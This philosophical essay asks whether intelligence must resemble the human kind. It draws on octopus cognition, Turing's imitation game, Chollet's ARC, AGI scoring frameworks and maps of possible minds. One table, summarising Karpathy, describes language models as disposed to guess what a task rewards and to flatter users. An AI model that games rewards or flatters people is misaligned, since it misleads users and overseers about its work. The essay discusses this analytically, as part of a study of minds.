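# Must intelligence resemble human intelligence, and what would a non-human mind count as its maximum?

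## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a mind has to resemble the human mind to be intelligent. Some think any sufficiently capable mind would reason much as people do, or even want what people want. Others think human intelligence is one arrangement among very many. A related disagreement is about what maximum intelligence would be. If a non-human mind tried to become as intelligent as possible, it would need some idea of what "more intelligent" means, and its idea might not be the human one. The same applies to a post-human, a being descended from humans or made by them, with capacities far outside the human range.

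The common octopus shows why the question is hard to settle by looking at behaviour. Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016), in *Pull or Push?*, taught seven wild-caught octopuses to open an L-shaped box containing a piece of shrimp. They then put a partition across the tank and stuck one leg of the box through a hole in it. The hole was so tight that the box would pass only if the animal levered it around its corner. Octopuses usually just pull on what they grasp, so each animal had to learn to stop doing that. Later the experimenters swapped the clear partition for an opaque one, turned the box upside down, and finally presented it in four orientations in random order. All seven animals reached the required success rate at every stage. Most slowed down on the first trial after a change and then recovered. In the last stage, they had no measurably greater trouble with one orientation than another.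 Richter and colleagues infer that the animals had learned a general strategy, not a memorised sequence of movements. With seven animals that inference is a bit shaky, but it seems safe to say that octopuses can learn an awkward task and keep coping when it changes.

The nervous system that does this is very unlike a human one. Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, reports that it has about 500 million neurons, most of them in the arms and only 45 to 50 million in the central brain. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms. The brain seems to choose and start an action, while circuits in the arm hold the details of the movement. In early experiments, the suckers of a severed arm kept grasping at things for up to three hours.

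Mammal brains contain a map of the body, in which different places correspond to different body parts. When researchers looked for such a map in the octopus brain by stimulating its highest motor centres, several arms moved in the same way, and the researchers could not make just one chosen arm move. A body map is an example of a representation, an internal state that encodes a distinction a brain or computer model uses. So two animals can both handle objects skilfully even if their brains represent their bodies quite differently, or if one brain has no such map.

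Barton and Barrett (2025) argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that researchers should not assume intelligent behaviour must come from a process like the human one. They are still willing to call an octopus's behaviour intelligent.

### A working definition of intelligence

To discuss such cases, we need a definition of intelligence that does not assume a human way of thinking. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they shared. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most also mention success of some kind, and learning or adapting to situations the individual could not have foreseen. Legg and Hutter summarize these features as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also turn this definition into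 a formula, but the verbal version is enough for now.

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Its environment is whatever it acts in and whatever gives it observations and possibly rewards. Legg and Hutter illustrate both terms with a game in which someone tosses two coins and a player guesses whether none, one or two will come up heads. A player who guesses right keeps the coins. The player is the agent, and the environment is everything that tosses the coins and pays out.

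A policy is the complete rule that fixes what an agent does after each possible history. "Always guess one" is a policy, and with two fair coins it is the best one, because one head comes up half the time and each of the other results only a quarter of the time. If the coins are bent so that each lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time and one head 18%. A player who always guesses one then does badly, while a player whose policy is to keep count and adjust will soon switch to two. The second policy is more intelligent because it does well with both kinds of coin.

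General intelligence is competence over a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, though people disagree about how wide the range has to be. Legg and Hutter show why range matters by comparing Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

Intelligence in this sense also differs from success on a particular occasion. In another of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each one, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player says yes, but the stranger has planned from the start to shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who had not spotted the pattern might have said no and lived. The sensible player still acted more intelligently, given the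 available evidence.

The same definition applies, without any change of wording, to an octopus, a person and a large language model. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Its environment may be only a conversation, or it may include a computer on which it can run programs and read the results. The model has no arms, and it cannot see unless its developers add that ability.

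The definition is this broad because it doesn't specify how an agent works inside or which goals it has. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and many people feel that such a machine would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how inefficient an agent is, so long as it actually succeeds across a huge range of problems. Understanding and consciousness likewise matter to their measure only insofar as they change what the agent can do. The agent can have any goal, but it must have one, because an observer would have no way to tell how intelligent an agent was if it pursued nothing.

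Barton and Barrett would object to the working definition. They think that intelligence, as a capacity that can be isolated in one species and compared with another's, is an abstraction from human culture and not a useful tool for comparing animals. They see an animal's senses and body as part of its thinking, so an experimenter who tries to control for them removes part of what there is to study. The working definition avoids some of this criticism because it names no human faculty such as planning or self-control. But somebody still has to choose the environments and decide what counts as success in them. Legg and Hutter remark that if the measure were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

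### Ways of resembling a human mind

When someone claims that an intelligent mind must be like a human one, the claim can concern any of these:

- Cognitive form, which is how a mind works: its architecture, senses, concepts, memory and way of learning.
- Reach, the set of things a mind could in principle understand or do, whatever time it takes.
- Final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake and not as a means to something else.
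- The standard of intelligence, the measure by which a mind, or its makers, judge one way of thinking better than another.

Two minds can match in some of these respects and differ in others, even when both are human. Two sisters may have the same kind of brain and be able to learn the same things, but one may want above all to be a basketball player and the other an actress. Their cognitive form and reach match, while their final goals differ. Psychologists also differ in their standards for intelligence. Among the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected, Alfred Binet's makes good sense in practical life central to intelligence, and Lewis Terman's defines intelligence as the ability to think abstractly. Binet and Terman would therefore have ranked some people differently.

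Engineers might one day change a mind's speed without changing its form. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, describes whole brain emulation, in which technicians would scan a brain slice by slice and run a model of it on a computer. If it worked, the emulation would keep the original brain's form, and presumably the person's goals, while perhaps thinking many times faster. Its reach would be the same, because reach doesn't depend on how long things take. Bostrom places programs whose designers borrow nothing from the brain at the other end of the range. Such a program could in principle match human reach with an alien form, and Block's enormous table is the extreme case.

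Shared goals do not bring shared form either. An octopus and a diver may both be after the same shrimp.

Whether a mind looks intelligent can depend on the standard used to judge it. Richter and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which octopuses failed to learn to pull a lever, a task like those given to laboratory rats. Octopuses look dull on that task, though they look rather bright on the one with the box in the hole. The *NSF Workshop Report* on intelligent behaviour across animal species also notes that tasks designed for land vertebrates are hard to translate for octopuses. The choice of standard matters for machines too. Feats of memory and mental arithmetic were once considered hallmarks of intelligence, but Legg and Hutter point out that they are trivial for a computer and so are weak evidence of how intelligent it is.

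### Defining the higher mind by comparison with humans

A human yardstick is a standard of intelligence defined by what humans can do or how they do it. The best-known definitions of a mind above the human level all use one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician Good (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones. He also thought its builders would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, so he treated humans as a model to study as well as a standard to surpass.

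*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence by comparison with human intelligence but does not require the two to be alike. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outdoes even the most gifted people in almost all areas, among them creative work in science, general wisdom and dealing with others. It could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he does not regard them as intellects, and they do much worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

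These definitions work well for saying when a machine has surpassed people, but they are much less useful after that point. If two machines both passed the test by a wide margin, the test would not show which was more intelligent. A mind might also be brilliant at things no human has ever attempted but bad at small talk. It would not qualify as a superintelligence, though this might be due more to the test's focus on human abilities than to a lack of intelligence.

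### What "maximum" can mean

A maximum is the highest level of intelligence possible under a stated standard. People use "the limits of intelligence" to mean at least four different things.

One meaning of "maximum" is the top score on a measure. In the game with fair coins, nobody, however intelligent, can expect to be right more than half the time, and always guessing one already achieves that. On a broader measure, the top score is harder to get. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, ranks highest in the ordering of agents from which Legg and Hutter derive their measure, but no computer could run it in full.

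Physics may impose another kind of limit. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a given volume can contain with a given amount of energy, and Bostrom uses it to argue that computing power cannot grow exponentially forever. The bound caps the memory of a mind of a given size. It does not by itself set a maximum intelligence, since a larger mind could hold more, and two minds with equal memories might differ greatly in how well they use them.

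"Maximum" can also mean complete reach, the ability to understand or do anything that any mind could, given enough time. A mind with complete reach could still score poorly. Legg and Hutter observe that trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually succeed without much intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of a later book by Bostrom, distinguishes direct reach from indirect reach. A very fast mind, a well-organised collective of smaller minds and a mind of higher quality are good at different tasks, so their direct reach differs. But each could eventually create the others, so their indirect reach would be the same. If that is right, minds with the same indirect reach could still perform very differently on every test with a time limit.

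Finally, a maximum can be an ideal, the way of thinking that a mind regards as best and tries to approach. An ideal may be unattainable, and no one needs to have measured it. Unlike a top score or a physical limit, which would exist whether or not any mind cared about it, an ideal affects what a mind does. Someone who shared Binet's idea of intelligence and wanted more of it would work on practical judgement, while someone who shared Terman's would work on abstraction. After years of effort, each might see no improvement in the other.

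### Four positions on human likeness

The main answers to whether intelligence must be humanlike concern different kinds of resemblance. For example, a person can accept that a non-human mind would have the same reach as a human one and still deny that it would have the same final goals.

- On one view human intelligence is the proper standard, because it is the clearest case of general intelligence anyone knows and gives the word most of its meaning.
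- A rival view treats human minds as a small region in what the philosopher Aaron Sloman called the space of possible minds, much of which may hold capable minds with other forms and other goals.
- Others hold that every truly general mind, however it came about, must share a common core with human minds, in its reach or in its basic ways of reasoning.
- The most sceptical position is that no intelligence is general, the human kind included, because every mind is fitted to some range of problems and does poorly outside it.

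## The case for taking human intelligence as the standard

The practical defence of the human standard is that humans are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. Defending the standard doesn't require believing that humans are the cleverest possible beings. Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and think that intelligence depends on a human-like body and way of life, or that a machine that matched human results by other means would still lack real intelligence. The practical defence is the easiest to accept because it requires no assumption about what other minds must be like.

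### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a game to avoid arguing over what the word "think" means. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine pretending to be a person, without seeing or hearing either, and has to work out which is which. The interrogator can ask about anything, so the machine may have to deal with sonnets, sums and chess problems. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

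The imitation game is attractive because people can run it without a theory of intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, wrote that whatever thinking turns out to be, "anything that could pass this test would surely have it".

Turing saw that the imitation game might be unfair to machines. A person pretending to be a machine would do badly because slow arithmetic would give him away, but no one would conclude that he couldn't think. A machine might also think, but in a way so different from ours that it loses. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine does win. Winning is therefore meant to be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary.

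In one of Turing's sample exchanges for the imitation game, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After a pause of about thirty seconds, the answer comes back as 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that is quick and accurate at sums has to hide this ability to pass for human. The game might therefore show that a machine has reached the human level, but it can't rank machines that exceed it.

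In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Robert French (1990) agrees that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but he thinks almost nothing except a human could pass. He imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its two philosophers cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify as flying anything they can't tell apart from a seagull on a radar screen. Their test correctly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, bats and hummingbirds, because it tests whether something flies like the island's seagulls.

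French backs this up with questions that depend on associations people pick up without noticing. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". An interrogator could time a group of people on such pairs the day before the game and then check which player matches their averages. If that seems unfair, she can instead ask the players to rate, out of ten, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal or dry leaves as a hiding place. Flugblogs is a terrible name, partly because it brings "ugly" and "blob" to mind, and a person might give the leaves a 4. French thinks a machine could answer such questions as people do only if it had lived as people do. He also sees no way to separate them from questions about intelligence itself. In a later paper, *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), he concludes that only a "physical, social and behavioural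 carbon copy" of a human could pass.

His prediction about machines now looks doubtful. Turney (2002), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body could answer subcognitive questions using statistics from a very large collection of text. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, which is full of human associations. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think language models have passed the Turing test and show signs of intelligence, people who think they have passed but are not intelligent, and people who deny that they have passed.

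French's point about measurement holds whichever side of that dispute is right. In his analogy, a machine that has absorbed human associations from text has become better at flying like a seagull, but an equally able machine that had learned from something else would still fail the test.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) also wants to measure machines against humans, though not by their conversation. He objects that the imitation game relies on judges who have no clear definition of intelligence to apply. He thinks skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence too. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and can probably learn many other things. But a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers' knowledge or from practically unlimited practice.

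Chollet describes a program that only stores situations with good responses and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough examples, it could play any video game well, but it would fail once the game changed much. The program resembles Ned Block's enormous lookup table, and Chollet, unlike Legg and Hutter, has a reason to rate it as less intelligent.

He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. What counts is how much skill it gets out of the knowledge it started with and the practice it has had. Leaving out some detail, his formula takes the average of this quantity over all the tasks in the range:

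value of the task × difficulty of generalizing ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalizing is hard when a learner can infer little from practice about what the final test will contain. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same level of skill at a new board game, one after fifty games and the other after fifty million. By Chollet's measure, the first is far more intelligent.

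Humans enter the formula through the value of each task, because someone has to decide which tasks count. Chollet thinks no mind is good at all possible tasks, as he had already argued in a 2017 essay. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but nobody is fit for the surface of Venus. People are good at finding short routes through a small set of points on a map, but surprisingly bad at finding the longest route through the same points. Chollet infers that intelligence can be measured only over a chosen range of tasks, and that for now people can sensibly assess it only over tasks relevant to humans. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's plan to place every agent on a single scale.

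This is hard to fault as practical advice for human researchers, but it gives a non-human mind no reason to choose the same tasks. Chollet himself calls the value of one range of tasks over another entirely subjective, and accepts that very different intelligences could exist and be worth having. A non-human mind could put its own tasks into the formula and get a different ranking.

Chollet turned the idea into a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no words or school learning, only a basic grasp of objects, goal-directed action, small numbers and simple geometry, which some developmental psychologists consider innate in humans. Chollet admits that a system without this knowledge would start at a disadvantage.

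Results on the ARC tests partly support Chollet. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, a difference that would be missed by measuring accuracy alone. But the sceptical speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence comes down to efficient learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the worry that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

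A score could also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With only a basic harness, a model might score well below humans on a set of such puzzles. The same model might match humans on the same puzzles if its developers supplied a harness that also kept notes on what it had tried and showed them to it again when they were useful.

Neither score would be a mistake. Nobody thinks of a human player's memory as equipment, but testers have to decide whether the software that keeps a model's notes is part of the test-taker. Their decision determines whether this imagined model has reached the human level.

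### Scoring machines on human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a much wider range of tests. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They start from humans because they regard humans as the only existing example of general intelligence.

Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on more than a century of test results. When the same people tend to do well on a group of tests, psychologists treat that group as evidence of one underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities from the theory and give each a maximum of 10 points, so that 100% signifies AGI. They describe the tasks but don't fix a set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the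 time. The table gives their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a connected passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
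| Working memory | Hold a short list in mind and rearrange it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the gist of a story later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
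| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Stronger models have appeared since, so the total scores are less interesting now than the unevenness across abilities, which is an example of what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls strange intelligence. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person who had never been able to store memories could not have learned any mathematics. Machines can evidently have one ability without another that it depends on in people, and this weakens the case for applying to them a classification of abilities that psychologists derived from human test results.

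Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total score can mislead, since a system with no long-term storage could score 90% and still be badly impaired. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength masks a weakness. For example, a model with a very large context (the material it can draw on while it works) can keep an entire codebase there and so appear to remember it, but they think this won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. A harness that keeps notes might be another such contortion, or it might be the memory of an unfamiliar kind of mind.

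Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the abilities equally, as they acknowledge, and chose which abilities to list. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the human model has sixteen broad abilities, and they leave out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. That makes sense for testing software, but it means that even a standard based so closely on humans covers only part of what humans can do.

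### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

A test designed for humans can overrate a machine that passes it in a way humans don't. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She suggests adapting the methods of psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists can't ask their subjects to explain themselves, and they have learned not to assume that a correct answer comes from adult human reasoning.

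Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Investigators found that he was responding to small, unintended movements by his questioners. The usual remedy is to change the test so that a suspected shortcut stops working. Richter and colleagues did something similar when they gave their octopuses an opaque partition and turned the box upside down.

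A test can also underrate a machine. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion. A nervous student may fail an exam on material she knows, and a language model may fail a test that demands something irrelevant to the ability in question. For example, a model asked whether a sentence is grammatical must make an explicit judgement about grammar as well as distinguish good sentences from bad ones. The researcher could instead check whether the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than a faulty version.

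*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a parallel example using false-belief tests, which psychologists use to find out whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A model not trained to follow instructions may not answer in the required format, yet the probabilities it gives to the possible endings may show the competence being tested.

Another bias comes from an inflated picture of humans, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to grammar, where researchers may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model but excuse human errors as slips. A fair comparison would give people and models matching tests and count the mistakes of both.

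These criticisms are compatible with keeping human intelligence as the standard. Grammar and the understanding of false beliefs are human abilities, and the proposed remedies are better ways of testing for them. The criticisms do give reason not to treat a low score as proof that an ability is missing, or a high score as proof that it works as it does in people.

### Bodies and tacit knowledge

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a more principled reason for doubting that machines could be intelligent. He argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people mostly cope with the world without following rules. An experienced driver sees at once what matters on the road, and that ability depends on a body, on human concerns and on long practice. Dreyfus was mainly criticising programs built from hand-written facts and rules. He did not object to the imitation game as a goal for engineers, which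 is one of French's criticisms of him.

The computer scientist Peter Denning also rejects the imitation game. In *Turing's Mistake*, Denning (2026) blames Turing for the ideas that intelligence can exist without a body and that such a game can confirm it. His main argument, which the publisher quotes in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, concerns tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. Denning finds it in common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. For example, a virtuoso violinist can play beautifully but be unable to tell a pupil how.

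Denning adds that computers can only work on what has a physical encoding, and that nobody knows how to encode tacit knowledge. His evidence includes Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to build a database of common-sense facts. After forty years it had 25 million entries, but Denning thinks they still didn't contain enough common sense to make an expert system a real expert. He thinks language models have the same problem, because they manipulate words without the experience that gives words their meaning. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad similarly holds that manipulating symbols is not enough for having a mind, however well an observer can interpret them.

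Cyc is good evidence that people can't write down everything they know, but much weaker evidence that a machine can't acquire such knowledge in some other way. Neural networks learn from examples and pick up abilities that no programmer has spelled out. Turing allowed for this in 1950, when he said that engineers might build a working machine by largely experimental methods and be unable to describe how it operates. Denning even expects neural networks to form tacit knowledge of their own, which humans won't be able to understand.

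If so, machines may never share a violinist's feel for music, and Denning may be right that they won't have human intelligence. But he also expects networks of machines to develop an intelligence that could cause people severe problems. He ranks it below human general intelligence, but that ranking relies on the human standard the argument was supposed to support.

Having a body is also not especially human. An octopus that levers a box through a tight hole relies on know-how that isn't in words, as the violinist does, and much of the control is in its arms. If intelligence requires a body, octopuses meet the requirement. The argument counts against software with no body, but it gives little reason to make the human body the standard for everything else.

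### Whether the process has to be human

The last version of the case is about how a mind thinks. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) distinguish human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as humans do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking the way humans do. They point out that a system could have either without the other, and they think AI research should pay more attention to human-like intelligence.

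One argument for taking human intelligence as the standard is that test scores reflect both ability and prior exposure to the material. A competent adult who has never studied a subject will fail an exam in it, and no one calls her unintelligent. A model may pass the same exam because the questions were in its training data. Outsiders can't correct for this, since they don't know exactly what the data contained. Another argument is that defining intelligence by results gives engineers no guidance about what to build.

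They propose instead a list of features drawn from human cognition. A truly intelligent system would combine several senses through some form of embodiment, have basic directives that shape what it learns, and keep reorganizing its knowledge. It would also have many specialised parts in close contact and something to coordinate them. In their terms, a system without the mechanism that an ability ordinarily requires only mimics that ability, even if it behaves the same way. They don't claim that mimicry is useless or that a system needs consciousness to avoid it, and they leave open whether a system with all the features on their list would be truly intelligent.

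Their complaint about exposure is serious, but Chollet addresses much of it without requiring a human process. He wants testers to use unfamiliar tasks and account for what a system already knew. As for guidance, a good plan for building something need not be a good definition of it. Engineers might learn a lot from seagulls and still count a helicopter as flying.

The notion of mimicry has a similar difficulty, because the mechanism that an ability "ordinarily" requires is usually the one found in humans. Human chess players rely on planning and learning, but Chollet notes that a program can win by shortcuts that have little to do with human thought. The program's wins are real, but it can do little else, and that would be a defect under Legg and Hutter's definition too.

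Two programs with the same test score may behave very differently when conditions change, and knowing how they work can help predict which one will still perform well. That is a good reason to examine how a machine works, but a mechanism unlike the human one could turn out to be more reliable.

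## The case that human minds are one kind among many

Octopuses show that a capable nervous system can be organised very differently from ours. The general argument for treating human minds as one kind among many extends the point to minds that nobody has met:

1. The form of a mind comes from the process that produced it.
2. Human minds came from one such process, the evolution of a particular line of social primates.
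3. Other processes are possible, such as evolution on another planet, or engineering.
4. So minds with other forms are possible.

The argument has a gap, because two different processes might produce the same form of mind. Whole brain emulation, for example, is nothing like evolution, but it would still produce a mind of human form. So the argument also needs at least one process that produces a different form. The octopus fills this gap for biology, since evolution made its nervous system too, but along a line of descent that split from ours more than 500 million years ago.

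The conclusion is only about cognitive form, so minds with other forms might or might not differ from us in what they are capable of. They might also want quite different things. Bostrom argues separately that more or less any final goal can go with any level of intelligence.

### Mapping minds instead of drawing a line

Aaron Sloman introduced the idea of a space of possible minds in a 1984 paper. He did not think a single line separates things with minds from things without them, or that the two lie on a smooth scale. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy explains in *The Universe of Minds* (2014) that Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do, and then to explain those abilities by how each system processes information.

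The survey would include many separate questions. Does the system do one thing at a time or many at once? Can it draw logical inferences, model other agents, put off a goal or change its own program? Does it have motives about its motives, as a smoker does who wants to stop wanting cigarettes? Several of the answers would differ between a chess computer and an octopus, and it would be odd to add them up and conclude that one had more mind than the other.

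Sloman later added a "niche space", the different sets of requirements a design might have to meet. He expected no single architecture to be the right one, since biology is full of different designs that succeed in different ways. Comparing two designs usually means describing trade-offs. For example, letting the arms control the details of a movement may suit an animal with eight flexible limbs but work poorly for one with two stiff ones.

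Murray Shanahan, who works on AI and consciousness, took up Sloman's phrase in an essay that RealClearBooks republished as *Conscious exotica* (2020). His space includes other animals, extraterrestrials, artificial minds, and creatures that could have evolved on Earth but didn't. He places minds on two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. People score high on both, while a brick scores zero on both. "Conscious exotica" would be beings that have rich experience but barely resemble us. A machine that talked just like a person but felt nothing would be in the opposite corner.

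Separating the axes helps because people easily mistake a lack of human-likeness for a lack of mind. Shanahan's map leaves out intelligence, though, and his 2018 talk, *The Space of Possible Minds*, treated the connection between intelligence and consciousness as a question to investigate. Putting human-likeness on a single axis also loses most of Sloman's detail, since an octopus and a language model might be equally unlike us but in completely different ways. Closer to Truth describes a later project in which Shanahan asks whether any coherent idea of consciousness could apply to conversational programs without bodies.

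### Counting possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, drew a different map of possible minds in his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. On it, all humans fit in a tiny dot. The dot sits inside a region of transhumans, who might be much cleverer than us but would still be people in some recognisable sense. Around that is a region of post-humans, meaning anything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the map is for all other minds, including AIs too odd to count even as post-human.

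Yudkowsky objected to the question "What will AIs do?" because AIs need not share an architecture. Humans share a brain architecture, so someone who knows a few humans can guess a lot about the others. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which both have ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years.

Yudkowsky supports this by counting possible designs. Suppose the complete design of a mind takes at most a trillion bits to write down. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 possible designs, a number roughly 300 billion digits long. One mind among these is enough to disprove a claim about all of them, or to prove that some mind has a certain property. He therefore advises against saying that all minds do something, or that none do.

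The number of possible designs is weaker evidence than it looks, because most strings of bits presumably describe nothing that works, and nobody knows how many describe minds. Some claims about all minds would also be true however many minds there are. Rice's theorem, in computer science, implies that no program can examine every other program and always decide correctly whether it will behave in some specified way. If minds are programs, no mind can do this either. Yudkowsky allows for such cases, because he says only that the space contains minds with almost any *logically consistent* property. His warning works best against generalisations that people reach by imagining what they would do in the machine's place.

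Yampolskiy defines a mind as any program that would show intelligence if run in a suitable body, real or simulated. Since a program is a string of 0s and 1s, each mind corresponds to a whole number. He offers two short proofs that there are infinitely many minds. First, we can copy a mind whose favourite number is N, change the copy's favourite number to N + 1, and repeat this forever. Second, we can make one mind pause for one nanosecond after every step, another pause for two, and so on.

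These proofs give endless minds but almost no variety. Minds that differ only in their favourite number have the same architecture, senses and way of learning, and the ones that pause are just slower. By this count, a girl who changes her favourite number from 7 to 8 becomes a different mind. Yampolskiy more or less accepts this, since he says that, taken to the extreme, learning anything new makes you a different mind. That may be a reasonable way to count minds, but it doesn't show how many *forms* of mind there are.

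Yampolskiy reports Ben Goertzel's classification of minds by their bodies, which includes minds that control several unconnected bodies or a changing number of them. J. Storrs Hall uses the term "allohuman" for minds that are as capable as human ones but in different areas. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, considers beings that can divide and merge at will. If such a being split, did two jobs and rejoined with the memories of both, its memory would work unlike any human's, and it might be unclear how many beings there were.

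Yampolskiy also argues that humans could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. Nobody could picture every state of such a mind separately, but people often understand something by grasping the rule it follows. Anyone can understand a counter that goes up by one every second, even if it has so many digits that it could show more numbers than a brain has states. A larger mind might still be beyond human understanding, but having more states doesn't by itself prove that it is.

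### What shaped animals and what shapes language models

Engineered minds used to be hypothetical in this argument. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in his November 2025 essay *The space of minds*, treats large language models as humanity's first contact with non-animal intelligence. He regards all animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in the space of possible minds, and he attributes the difference between animals and language models to what the processes that produced them reward.

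| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Main pressure | Surviving and reproducing in a dangerous physical world | Imitating human text, then earning rewards on set tasks and approval from users |
| Likely dispositions | Fear, anger, disgust, curiosity, drives for power and status | Guessing what a task rewards, flattering the user |
| Social life | Much of the brain's effort goes into allies, rivals and what others are thinking | Users' ratings influence which versions developers keep |
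| Failing at one task | May be fatal, which favours all-round ability | Usually harmless, which allows very uneven ability |

His example of unevenness is counting the letter r in "strawberry", which some otherwise impressive models got wrong. He notes other differences too. For example, an animal learns all its life, while a language model usually starts each conversation from the same fixed weights, the numbers its training produced. But he thinks the difference in pressures is the most important, because it determines where each kind of mind ends up in the long run.

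Karpathy probably exaggerates how general animals have to be. An animal only has to cope with the tasks it meets in its own way of life. The octopuses that couldn't learn to pull a lever didn't need that skill to survive, and nothing in their evolution would have prepared them for it.

There is also some doubt about how different the two processes are. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that brains also came from nested optimization. Evolution adjusted the genome for survival and reproduction, but the genome is too small to contain everything an animal needs to know, such as its mother's face, so much is left to learning. Training teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and the essay argues that, at the same level of description, a brain predicts its next sensory input. People and language models look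 like products of rather similar processes at that level, though not at the more detailed level Karpathy considers.

I doubt that either level is correct for every purpose, but the argument from process to form depends on which one we choose. The argument works only if the differences between two processes affect the finished mind. A drive to reproduce obviously affects an animal, but it is much less obvious that running on silicon must affect how a mind arranges its concepts.

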